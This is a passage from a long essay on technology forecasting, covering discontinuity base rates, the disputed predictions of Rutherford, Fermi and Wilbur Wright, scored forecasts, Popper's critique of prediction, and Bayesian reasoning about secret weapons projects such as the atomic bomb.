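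This happens to match AI Impacts' rate of one large jump per trend per thousand years. The match is limited evidence for that rate, because Sempere took his factor of a third from AI Impacts' results and the two projects counted different things over different periods.

He acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities will probably find too many of them. His judgements were broad. For example, the aviation entry in his *Added techprior database* (2020) lists the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity because they were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is an opinion of the brothers rather than a measurement of aircraft.

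A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two sets of results in a comment. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. He had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven. That supports his guess of a third, but seven cases are very few. The true share could plausibly be between a tenth and four-fifths, which would put the base rate between about 2 and 20 per cent. The researcher also pointed out that some of the entries, such as robotics, are whole fields. A broad enough field will probably contain a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare.

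### Does the choice of measure decide the answer?

Another commenter rejected the whole exercise. He argued that somebody with enough hindsight and time in the archives can always find a measure on which an event looks smooth, and that even coronavirus case counts follow a smooth line. If a few specialists watched some number rise for years without knowing what it would lead to, he wrote, their graph does not make the result gradual for anyone else. He would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, for example whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs.

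The choice of measure can also exaggerate an advance. The first transatlantic telegraph was over two thousand years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts notes that the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which by that measure is infinitely many years of progress.

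Even after the measure is chosen, the scale can change the result. Sempere also studied round-the-world travel times. When aeroplanes took the record in 1931, they were 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is counted in days saved, and about 40 years ahead if it is counted in halvings of the journey time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first method and 27 by the second. Counting days saved is hard to defend over a long period, because a journey time that falls by a fixed amount every year eventually drops below zero.

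Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth measures. For example, he counted radar as a jump even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War, because the versions came so quickly. If he had been too inclined to see continuity, his 24 per cent would be an underestimate. AI Impacts excluded measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and close copies of measures already known to jump.

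These replies deal with silly measures, but they don't settle a choice between two sensible ones, such as explosive power per kilogram and per dollar. That choice should depend on the decision being made. An air force that wants to know how much destruction one aircraft can carry needs power per kilogram, which jumped in 1945. Power per dollar had not improved, and that is the measure for a treasury that wants the most destruction for its money. The commenter is right that technologies have no single rate of jumping, but the rate is not arbitrary once the purpose is stated. People still have to choose the measure in advance, though, and in 1938 hardly anyone had a reason to plot the energy per kilogram of explosives. The plot would have misled anyone who did.

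### Jumps without surprise, and surprise without jumps

If a measure has a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump each year, someone who watches it for ten years has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Someone who watches 38 unrelated measures with that rate over the same period has nearly a one in three chance of seeing at least one. A forecaster can therefore safely ignore jumps when extending any single trend for a few years, but would be wrong to plan as if no technology will ever make one.

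The base rate is only a starting point for people who know nothing specific about the technology. In January 1939, it would have implied about a 0.6 per cent chance of a large jump in explosives by the end of 1944. A physicist who had just heard about fission had good reason to put the chance much higher.

A jump also doesn't have to surprise anyone. Governments developed the Paris Gun, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile in secret, but people built or pursued the other seven technologies on AI Impacts' list more or less in the open. Londoners could watch the Great Eastern being built beside the Thames for years, and aviators competed publicly to make the first non-stop Atlantic crossing. Even the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, caused little alarm when the Soviet Union announced its test.

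The first Soviet atomic bomb caught the CIA unprepared, even though it did not put any measure of explosives ahead of its past trend. It was about as powerful as Fat Man, which the United States had used four years earlier.

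## Do famous failed predictions show that experts cannot see a breakthrough coming?

The CIA's analysts had to guess at work they could not see, but Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright knew their own subjects as well as anyone alive. Each is nonetheless famous for dismissing a breakthrough that came within ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ord, who both write about catastrophic risk, used all three examples as part of a general argument about forecasting, Yudkowsky in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

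Ord thinks that when an eminent scientist confidently calls a technology impossible or remote, other people should become more sceptical of the technology but should not "bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, to the scientists building them as well as to the public.

He also offers an explanation. People who can't see how to do something tend to say it is fifty years off, and they feel equally ignorant whether the answer is two years away or fifty. They judge the difficulty by the tools they have now, although later tools will be better. And the date depends on what the best-informed people know, which most forecasters don't know. If he is right, the three remarks are examples of a common pattern.

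In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird (2020) went through the cases one by one. He largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky about what people should do, but thinks the cases support their views less clearly than the two men suggest.

### What Rutherford said in Leicester

Several versions survive of what Rutherford said about atomic energy at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933, and the predictions in them differ. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature* five days later, left out the qualification and called such hopes "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable from London printed in New Zealand's Otago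 Daily Times under the heading "A theory exploded", said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. In a 1939 biography, the physicist A. S. Eve reports Rutherford as saying that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Rutherford's statement was true in the version with the qualification and false in Eve's version, although he put it there as a belief about what was likely. It is hard to judge how wrong he was because we don't know which version he said, and he may have said both.

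He was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. Each split nucleus released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions produced. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, therefore considers the remark perfectly reasonable, and compares the method to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine.

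This defends Rutherford only on protons. His own laboratory had discovered the neutron the year before, and the *Nature* report of his talk predicts that it will prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Szilard's chain reaction depended on neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because they have no electric charge. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Millikan and Isidor Rabi agreed with Rutherford in less colourful language, so Yudkowsky and Ord's argument does not depend on him alone.

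Ord writes that Szilard discovered the chain reaction "the very next morning". In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled reading about the speech in a newspaper and having the idea as he crossed a London street at a traffic light. He was not sure whether the meeting was in August, September or October, so his account can't establish the day. Ord acknowledges in a footnote that people dispute the timing.

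The interval between the speech and Szilard's idea matters less than it seems, because in 1933 Szilard had a mechanism but knew of no element that would make it work. Rutherford's forecast failed when Fermi's reactor first ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than nine years after the speech. Eve's version of the forecast, which concerned commercial value, failed only in the 1950s, when nuclear power stations began to supply electricity.

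Ord also says that Rutherford's pessimism irritated Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. Aird thought this made the error less surprising, since the forecast had helped cause its own failure. A commenter replied that it made the error more surprising, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery. Both seem to overstate the importance of the connection. Several physicists thought of a chain reaction soon after they heard about fission, so someone would have had the idea by early 1939 even if Rutherford had not provoked Szilard.

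Rutherford may also not have meant what he said. Ord cites the historian John Jenkin for the possibility that he was deliberately playing down a potential weapon. Badash and colleagues give some evidence on each side. In a public lecture in 1916, Rutherford hoped that nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he also told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atoms could disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours, and that he slept soundly at night. Much the same argument misled Otto Frisch about uranium ore in 1939. Rutherford had little reason to make this argument to a friend if he privately thought the danger was real, but he made it years before the speech in Leicester and could have changed his mind.

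Ord thinks it does not matter whether Rutherford was concealing something, since the public could not rely on his statement either way. Aird thinks it does matter, because if he was, the case is a reason to distrust experts who may want to keep a danger quiet, but it is not evidence of how well they forecast.

### Fermi's ten per cent

The story about Fermi also comes from Szilard's recollections, which his widow and a colleague published after both men had died. Fermi said "Nuts!" when Rabi passed on Szilard's request for secrecy. Rabi and Szilard then went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant, and he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he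 would get excited.

Szilard did not date the conversation, but he placed it after news of fission arrived in January 1939 and before his 2 February letter to Joliot-Curie. Fermi was giving odds on whether a chain reaction was possible, not on when someone would produce one. The evidence changed within weeks, when experiments at Columbia and in Paris found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi then spent the spring working with Szilard on how to build a reactor.

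Later accounts present Fermi's ten per cent estimate in different ways. Ord's main text gives only the "remote possibility" and leaves the figure to a footnote. Yudkowsky's essay describes Fermi as 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, which is the same estimate but sounds much more like a dismissal. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a later book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, includes the ten per cent and Rabi's reply, but presents "Nuts!" as Fermi's answer to whether chain reactions were possible. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but he had not kept the reference.

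Aird points out that Fermi may have been well calibrated, and that only his other forecasts could show whether he was. If events he gave a ten per cent chance happened half the time, a success would be five times as likely as if he were well calibrated. One success would therefore be useful evidence that he was poorly calibrated if someone had picked a forecast of his at random, but people remember this forecast because the chain reaction worked.

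Some readers of Aird's post were not persuaded, and one argued that a correct forecast in misleading words does as much harm as a wrong one, since both mislead the listener. That is true of anyone who heard "remote possibility" and did not ask what it meant. Aird answers that bad wording is easy to fix by asking for a number, as Rabi did. But asking for a number does not help if the expert's estimate is bad, and it may make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

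The same reader made a better point, which was that in January 1939 Fermi lacked the information to tell whether a chain reaction was possible, even though he was one of the world's best nuclear physicists and was less than four years from running one. His estimate of ten per cent may still have been sensible. This supports Ord's advice not to rely on such forecasts, but it does not show that Fermi was bad at making them. If Fermi made a mistake, it was to treat a ten per cent chance of an atomic bomb as a reason to do nothing about secrecy.

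### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright's forecast has the weakest source of the three. It comes from a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, when he was already famous for having flown. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Aird suggests that Wright could have invented the story to make the achievement more impressive, misremembered what he said in a way that made a better story, or really said it but only out of frustration. The brothers were flying a new glider in 1902, which suggests that Wilbur had not given up hope.

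Ord also refers to a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought that heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away. Yudkowsky links to such a list, but it gives no sources. Aird checked its first and last quotations and could confirm only the first.

One of Aird's critics replied that he had only speculated about Wright and had offered no evidence that the remark was insincere. Another complained, fairly, that people can always find a reason not to count a bad forecast as a serious one. Anyone who excludes casual remarks that proved wrong should also exclude casual remarks that proved accurate, and should ideally set the rule before learning which forecasts failed.

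A sincere "fifty years" could also have been a good forecast. Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year, whatever has happened so far. The average remaining wait is fifty years right up to the breakthrough, yet about one such technology in twenty-five will arrive within two years of the forecast. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made this point with a twenty-sided die. Someone waiting to roll a one expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

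So experts may be perfectly calibrated even when they say a technology is decades away and it appears five years later. That makes such forecasts poor evidence that experts are bad judges, but it doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's practical warning, because experts calibrated in this way would give no notice of a breakthrough. In practice, the people closest to an invention usually do get some notice. The Wrights' gliders improved a great deal between 1901 and 1903, and Wilbur had good reason to shorten his estimate well before the first powered flight.

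The atomic bomb is a mixed case for Yudkowsky's five-year rule. More than five years before Hiroshima, Frisch and Peierls thought a bomb was within reach and Bohr did not. Yudkowsky grants that some people may forecast correctly but doubts that anyone could identify them at the time. The British government identified Frisch and Peierls by asking the MAUD Committee to check their calculation.

### Four failures out of how many?

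Aird counts four cases, because Yudkowsky also cites the general surprise at nuclear weapons. He argues that even if all four were clear forecasting failures, they would show only that experts can be wrong, because they were chosen by people who wanted examples of failure. He quotes another researcher's complaint that writers list either prescient forecasts or failed ones, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting.

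Atomic energy could supply examples for a list of failed predictions or a list of successful ones. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel set the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, within a year of the actual date, and an atomic war in 1956. A writer who quoted only Soddy and Wells could make the bomb seem easy to foresee.

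The effect of selecting only failures is large and can be calculated. Suppose there are 500 recorded forecasts in which an expert called some technology impossible or remote, and each succeeds or fails independently. If experts are wrong 1 per cent of the time, there will be five failures on average, and about a 74 per cent chance that a diligent searcher could find at least four. If experts are wrong half the time, the chance is practically 100 per cent. Finding at least four failures is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if experts are wrong half the time as if they are wrong 1 per cent of the time. Someone who initially considered the two error rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 58 per cent.

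| How the four failures came to light | Chance if experts err 1% of the time | Chance if experts err 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody searched 500 forecasts for failures | 74% | Almost 100% |
| Somebody searched 100 forecasts | 1.8% | Almost 100% |
| Somebody searched 20 forecasts | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| Somebody picked four forecasts at random, and all had failed | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16 |

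The conclusion depends on the figure of 500, which is only an assumption. Four failures among 20 forecasts would almost rule out an expert error rate of 1 per cent. But experts have surely made more than 20 such forecasts. Invention & Technology names five famous physicists who dismissed atomic energy, which is only one technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, responded to Aird by counting technologies instead of forecasts. If there have been only a hundred really important technologies, he wrote, and atomic weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies have caught almost the whole world by surprise. This seems the right thing to count for someone worried about the next important technology. The percentage would be higher if others on the list also came as surprises. But Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way to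 choose the hundred, and a longer list would give a lower percentage. His figure is also an estimate of how often important technologies surprise the world, so we can infer little from it about how often experts are wrong when they call a technology remote.

Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same few cases. He thought this was most likely because they had read each other, but that it might also be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find. Such failures are not very hard to find, though. A Japanese navy committee did not expect an American bomb during the war, and two biologists called cloning a mammal impossible. Both predictions were made before the event, so they are better examples than a remark that Wilbur Wright recalled in a speech. But a historian also has to search for them, and the calculation applies to them as it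 does to Rutherford.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

A fairer test is to check every forecast on a list. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

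The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The worst included human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, warns that it is hard to say how good 45 per cent is, because many of the forecasts were ambiguous and nobody in 1967 had asked other experts about the same hundred innovations.

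Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticise. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They might have meant only that this share of the innovations was likely, but another list in the book makes that doubtful. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought the first hundred were more likely than these, they must have given each a probability above 83 per cent. They seem to have expected five to ten of the hundred to fail, and about 55 did. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

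Kahn and Wiener's errors were the opposite of Rutherford's, because they expected technologies that did not come. This is partly because a list of expected innovations can include false alarms but not technologies the forecasters never thought of. Their book also lists ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000. Scoring that list would come closer to testing Yudkowsky's claim, but Albright scored only the hundred innovations they expected.

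Other evaluations have found forecasters more accurate. In a 2018 study, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged that 1990s forecasts of military technology around 2020 were, overall, quite accurate. They also found that accuracy differed greatly between technologies that gather or process information and those that work mainly by physical effects. A reputation for accurate forecasting in one field may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in another, even within military technology.

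In artificial intelligence, experts seem recently to have erred in the same direction as Rutherford. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and from people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent results on standard tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is better evidence than a famous quotation because the institute asked a whole panel before anyone knew the results. But it covers only one field, where progress has been unusually fast, and test results do not establish how soon the systems will transform work or become dangerous.

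The wording of a question also matters a great deal. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for a 2017 paper. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. Others, asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, gave a 50% chance of that within 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. But a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two answers can't both be good forecasts.

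These results don't support applying a single correction to all expert forecasts. Moving every predicted date earlier because of Rutherford's mistake would have made Kahn and Wiener's list even less accurate.

### Dangers that people expected too soon

People have also expected dangerous technologies too early. As Badash and colleagues describe, the discovery of radium led to decades of predictions about atomic energy. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether cyclists would soon light their way with discs of radium, and newspapers calculated how far an ounce would drive a car. In 1903 Rutherford joked that a suitable detonator might start a wave of disintegration that would turn the whole earth into helium, which led to the idea that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe. A government that prepared for atomic weapons in 1903 would have been about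 forty years early and would not have known which element to watch.

Molecular nanotechnology is a more recent case. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. He warned that copies which escaped control might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. By October 2026, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler.

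Joy said only that it was "quite likely", so one failure does not prove his estimate wrong, just as one success does not prove Fermi's wrong. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that such assemblers could not work, because the fingers needed to move single atoms would be too fat for the space and would stick to the atoms they held. Like Rutherford's, this was a confident dismissal by an eminent scientist, but it has held so far for a quarter of a century. It is not on the usual lists of famous predictions, though it will probably be added if somebody builds an assembler.

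## What are forecasts worth when decisive work may be hidden or not yet discovered?

Ernest Rutherford underestimated atomic energy, and Bill Joy overestimated nanotechnology. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that better judgement could not prevent such mistakes, because the future depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. If his argument applies to every kind of forecast, there is little point in asking how likely a dangerous invention is.

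### What Popper argued

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws or patterns in history and use them to predict where humanity is heading. One of his main targets was Marxism. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
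3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history that predicts societies as theoretical physics predicts planets.
5. Therefore the historicists' main aim is misconceived.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

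Popper called the second step decisive and thought it convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full, with good reason to believe it, would already have made it. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani traces the formal proof to another of Popper's books, *The Open Universe*, where Popper credits the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. Roughly, the proof is that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results, because it would first have to do the work that leads to them.

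Admirers have drawn sweeping conclusions from this. Routledge, the book's publisher, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan as saying that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Masrani writes that Popper proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity.

Popper said that he had refuted only predictions of history that the growth of knowledge might upset, and that economists could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. This doesn't obviously leave room for forecasts of new technology, since new knowledge can upset those more easily than almost any other prediction.

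### What forecasters can still say

Someone can guess what a discovery will be before it is made, as Ida Noddack did with fission. But she could not show that her guess was right, and Popper said nobody could have that kind of knowledge in advance.

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of a discovery without being able to describe it. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year from the numbers in earlier years, without knowing what the inventions will be. Similarly, the rate of about one large jump per thousand years in a measured trend lets forecasters roughly estimate the chance of a jump without knowing what would cause it. Popper would have objected to this too, because he denied that past frequencies can justify beliefs about the future, but his objection applies equally to fire insurance, which few people reject.

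People often know which question matters before they can answer it. In February 1939 physicists did not know how many neutrons a fission releases, but they knew why the number mattered and how to measure it. Anyone who followed the field could have predicted that an answer would come within months and worked out what a high or low number would mean.

Known physics also limits how much energy a fission bomb can release from each kilogram of uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. By Meitner and Frisch's figure for a single fission, splitting all of them would release as much energy as just under 20,000 tons of TNT. No improvement in bomb design could raise that limit. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 13,000 tons from 51 kilograms, or 1.3 per cent of the limit for that amount.

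This limit applies only to fission. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the hydrogen bomb, can release about four times as much energy per kilogram. Einstein's equation relating mass and energy limits any process to the equivalent of about 21 million tons of TNT per kilogram. A limit is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and the supposed 30-kelvin limit on superconductors turned out to be wrong.

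### Laws and trends

Masrani was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel had pointed out that astronomers and climatologists make successful long-range predictions. He argued that predicting the climate of 2100 and predicting the arrival of dangerous artificial intelligence differ in degree but not in kind. He also asked whether people should do nothing about a problem just because they can't predict it in Popper's sense.

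Masrani replies that predicting a comet's return differs in kind from forecasting technology. Astronomers can say when Halley's Comet will return because the laws of gravitation hold everywhere and always, but forecasters of technology mostly rely on trends, which eventually stop. For example, a child who grows one foot in its first year and two in its second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

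The distinction is useful, and it would have helped anyone who believed the curve that predicted an infinitely large warship by 1869. But it doesn't separate the climate from technology as cleanly as Masrani wants. The greenhouse effect follows from physical laws, but how much fuel people burn by 2100 depends on inventions, prices and elections. Climatologists therefore make a prediction for each of several emissions paths, which is the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed. Since a trend may stop, it makes sense to give a wide range of dates rather than none, because somebody still has to decide whether to prepare.

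Popper's argument also applies only to what nobody knows yet. By 1944 thousands of people knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb, and outsiders didn't know only because nobody had told them. No logical barrier prevents a spy, a defector or a careful reader of journals from discovering a hidden project. The forecaster's difficulty is deciding what to believe when none of them has reported anything.

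### How much silence proves

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival government has a secret weapons project, and then hears nothing. Out of a thousand such situations, a hundred would involve a real project. If real projects go unseen 70 per cent of the time, the analyst would hear nothing in seventy of those hundred cases and in all nine hundred of the others. The chance that a project exists, given that the analyst has heard nothing, is therefore 70 out of 970, or about 7 per cent. If real projects go unseen only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is 20 out of 920, or about 2 per cent.

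| Chance that a real project would go unseen | Chance of a project, after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 70% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

To bring the chance below 1 per cent, the analyst would need to be able to detect about nine real projects in ten.

These figures assume that nobody ever reports a project that doesn't exist. Suppose instead that rumours circulate in one out of ten situations without a project. Silence is then slightly weaker evidence that there is no project. A single unconfirmed rumour raises the chance of a project from 10 to 25 per cent if the analyst detects 30 per cent of real ones. Even with sources good enough to detect 80 per cent, it raises the chance only to 47 per cent, so a project is still slightly less likely than not.

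Each additional year without detection is only weak evidence that no secret project exists if an agency would miss one for the same reason every year. If an analyst had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting a project each year, five silent years would reduce the probability that one exists from 10 per cent to just under 2. But the years are independent only if the reasons for missing the project change. An agency with no agents in a country will probably miss the same project every year. In the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the fifteenth quiet year was hardly more reassuring than the fifth. A new project may also have started in the meantime.

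### What makes a project visible

The analyst's hardest task is to estimate how likely a real project is to be seen. Ord divides the work on the atomic bomb into "insight", in which a few talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", which takes money and large amounts of ordinary labour. Los Alamos and the project's other research accounted for only 8 per cent of its cost. Outsiders had almost no chance of detecting the ideas, but a much better chance of noticing the factories those ideas required. A technology that needs more insight and little grind could come close to completion with little for outsiders to see.

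Materials can reveal a secret project if they are rare and have few other uses. By Ord's figures, the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium and 2,000 tonnes of unusually pure graphite. A heavy-water reactor would have needed only one or two tonnes of uranium, compared with about fifty for a graphite reactor, so the uranium purchases would have been easier to hide. But very few plants made heavy water, and the Allies noticed German interest in the Norwegian one.

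The number of people on a project matters because any of them may talk. If each worker has a one in ten thousand chance each year of revealing something important, a project with 125,000 workers would average twelve or thirteen leaks a year, while a project with a hundred workers would have a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year. This calculation leaves out differences in how free workers are to talk. The prisoners who worked at Germany's nerve-agent factory, for example, were less free to talk than ordinary employees.

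A leak must also reach someone who is looking for it. Soviet intelligence had large networks abroad, including recruits from Cambridge, where one former student estimated that about 150 people belonged to communist cells. Ord finds it puzzling that the British and Americans spied so little on the German bomb programme, given how much they feared it. Their ignorance in 1943 was therefore only weak evidence that Germany was or wasn't making progress.

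### Ord's diagram of the bomb

An analyst who doesn't know whether a project exists can still list what it would need. Ord drew the requirements for the atomic bomb as nested boxes, stacked vertically if all were necessary and placed side by side if any one would do.

At the top level, a bomb required the basic concepts, a major political commitment and the development of the weapon. The basic concepts were fission and the chain reaction, and both were necessary. Development could follow either of two routes:

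- A uranium-235 bomb required the idea of using fast neutrons, natural uranium, a method of isotope separation and a gun-type design that fired one piece of uranium at another. The diagram gives four methods of separation, but one of them, the thermal method that Frisch and Peierls had proposed, could not do the whole job.
- A plutonium bomb required the idea of using plutonium, an efficient reactor layout, a graphite or heavy-water reactor, a way of extracting the plutonium and an implosion design.

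There were therefore five complete routes to a bomb, three through uranium-235 and two through plutonium. A country stuck on one could try another, and the Americans pursued several at once.

Ord also rated how hard each step was, based on how long it took and how many countries failed at it. Some obstacles were hard to anticipate. Soviet physicists considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, so they concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. They corrected this in 1943, after their spies reported otherwise. The Germans mostly arranged their uranium in layers. The best arrangement was a lattice of separate pieces spaced through the moderator. They first tried it in February 1945 and came close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

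### Filling in the boxes in July 1939

The diagram was drawn with hindsight, and a forecaster in the summer of 1939 would have had to leave much of it blank.

| Prerequisite | What a forecaster could have filled in | What he could not |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | Published results and theory | Nothing important |
| Chain reaction | Measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons | Proof that one would run |
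| Political commitment | Very little in public | The secret German project, and American decisions still to come |
| Natural uranium | Known mines | Who would buy the ore for a bomb |
| Fast-neutron bomb | Perrin's published critical mass of 13 to 44 tons | The idea itself, and a critical mass in kilograms |
| Isotope separation | The task, and some laboratory methods | A method that worked on a large scale, and its cost |
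| Reactor | Szilard's lattice, if he knew Szilard | Good measurements of graphite |
| Plutonium | Nothing | The element and its use in a bomb |
| Implosion | Nothing | The idea, and the reason for needing it |

Even with this incomplete diagram, he would have known what to watch. A government that wanted a bomb had to obtain uranium and either separate its isotopes or find a way to avoid separating them. Large orders for uranium ore, or the disappearance of specialists in isotope separation, would have been much better warning signs than another article about the energy in the atom.

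He could also have used the diagram to estimate the probability of a bomb, by multiplying the chances of the necessary steps. Suppose he gave a 90 per cent chance that the physics would work, a 30 per cent chance that some government would make a major commitment, and a 20 per cent chance that development would then succeed within six years. The chance of a bomb in that time would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 5 per cent. But plutonium, which nobody had discovered, offered a second route. If that route had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one route succeeded would rise to 36 per cent, and the chance of a bomb to almost 10 per cent. Leaving out plutonium would therefore have nearly halved his estimate.

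The routes were not really independent, since both needed uranium and the same political decision. Multiplying probabilities can mislead in other ways too. Someone who divides a technology into twenty steps and gives each an 80 per cent chance gets about 1 per cent, which is far too low if a determined government can solve one problem after another. Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high. Physicists at Los Alamos did not realise at first that plutonium would need implosion. Ord suggests that if they had known earlier, they might have given up on plutonium, which worked very well in the end.

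Such a diagram is most useful for conditional forecasts. In 1939 nobody could have given a reliable date for the first bomb. But once a country had a working reactor, an analyst who knew about it could have used the American timetable to make a good estimate of when that country would have a bomb, as the Soviet case showed.

### When a 10 per cent chance is enough

A forecast can be worth acting on even if the event is unlikely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is secretly building a weapon and will use it. The attack would do $50 billion of damage to an unprepared country but only $20 billion to one that had spent $1 billion on defences.

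Without defences, the expected loss is 10 per cent of $50 billion, or $5 billion. With them, it is the $1 billion cost of the defences plus 10 per cent of $20 billion, a total of $3 billion. The government should prepare, although nine times out of ten the attack will not come and critics will say that it wasted a billion dollars. If it faced ten unrelated dangers like this one and prepared for them all, there would still be about a one in three chance that none occurred.

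There is often no very good basis for an estimate like the 10 per cent, but the government doesn't need an exact figure. The defences cost $1 billion and save $30 billion if the attack comes, so they are worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above one in thirty, or about 3.3 per cent. Two advisers who put the chance at 6 and 15 per cent disagree about the rival, but both should support building the defences.

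Hearing nothing from a warning service should change the government's decision if it moves the estimate past this threshold. If the service would miss 70 per cent of such projects, its silence lowers the chance of a project to 7 per cent, and the government should still prepare. The chance falls to 2 per cent with a service that would miss only 20 per cent, so the government can hold off and build defences only if a project is detected. This would reduce its expected loss from $3 billion to about $2.7 billion, making the better service worth up to about $320 million. That assumes the warning comes early enough to build the defences and that there are no false alarms.

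The example leaves out any harm the preparations might do. Enrico Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was enough to justify delaying some physics papers, which did little harm. A crash programme to build the bomb first was harder to justify, because it could create the danger that people feared.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, because governments respond to forecasts about their rivals. McDonough argues that Karl Marx helped to defeat his own prediction of a socialist revolution, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them. This is plausible but hard to prove, since workers' living standards also rose for reasons unrelated to Marx.

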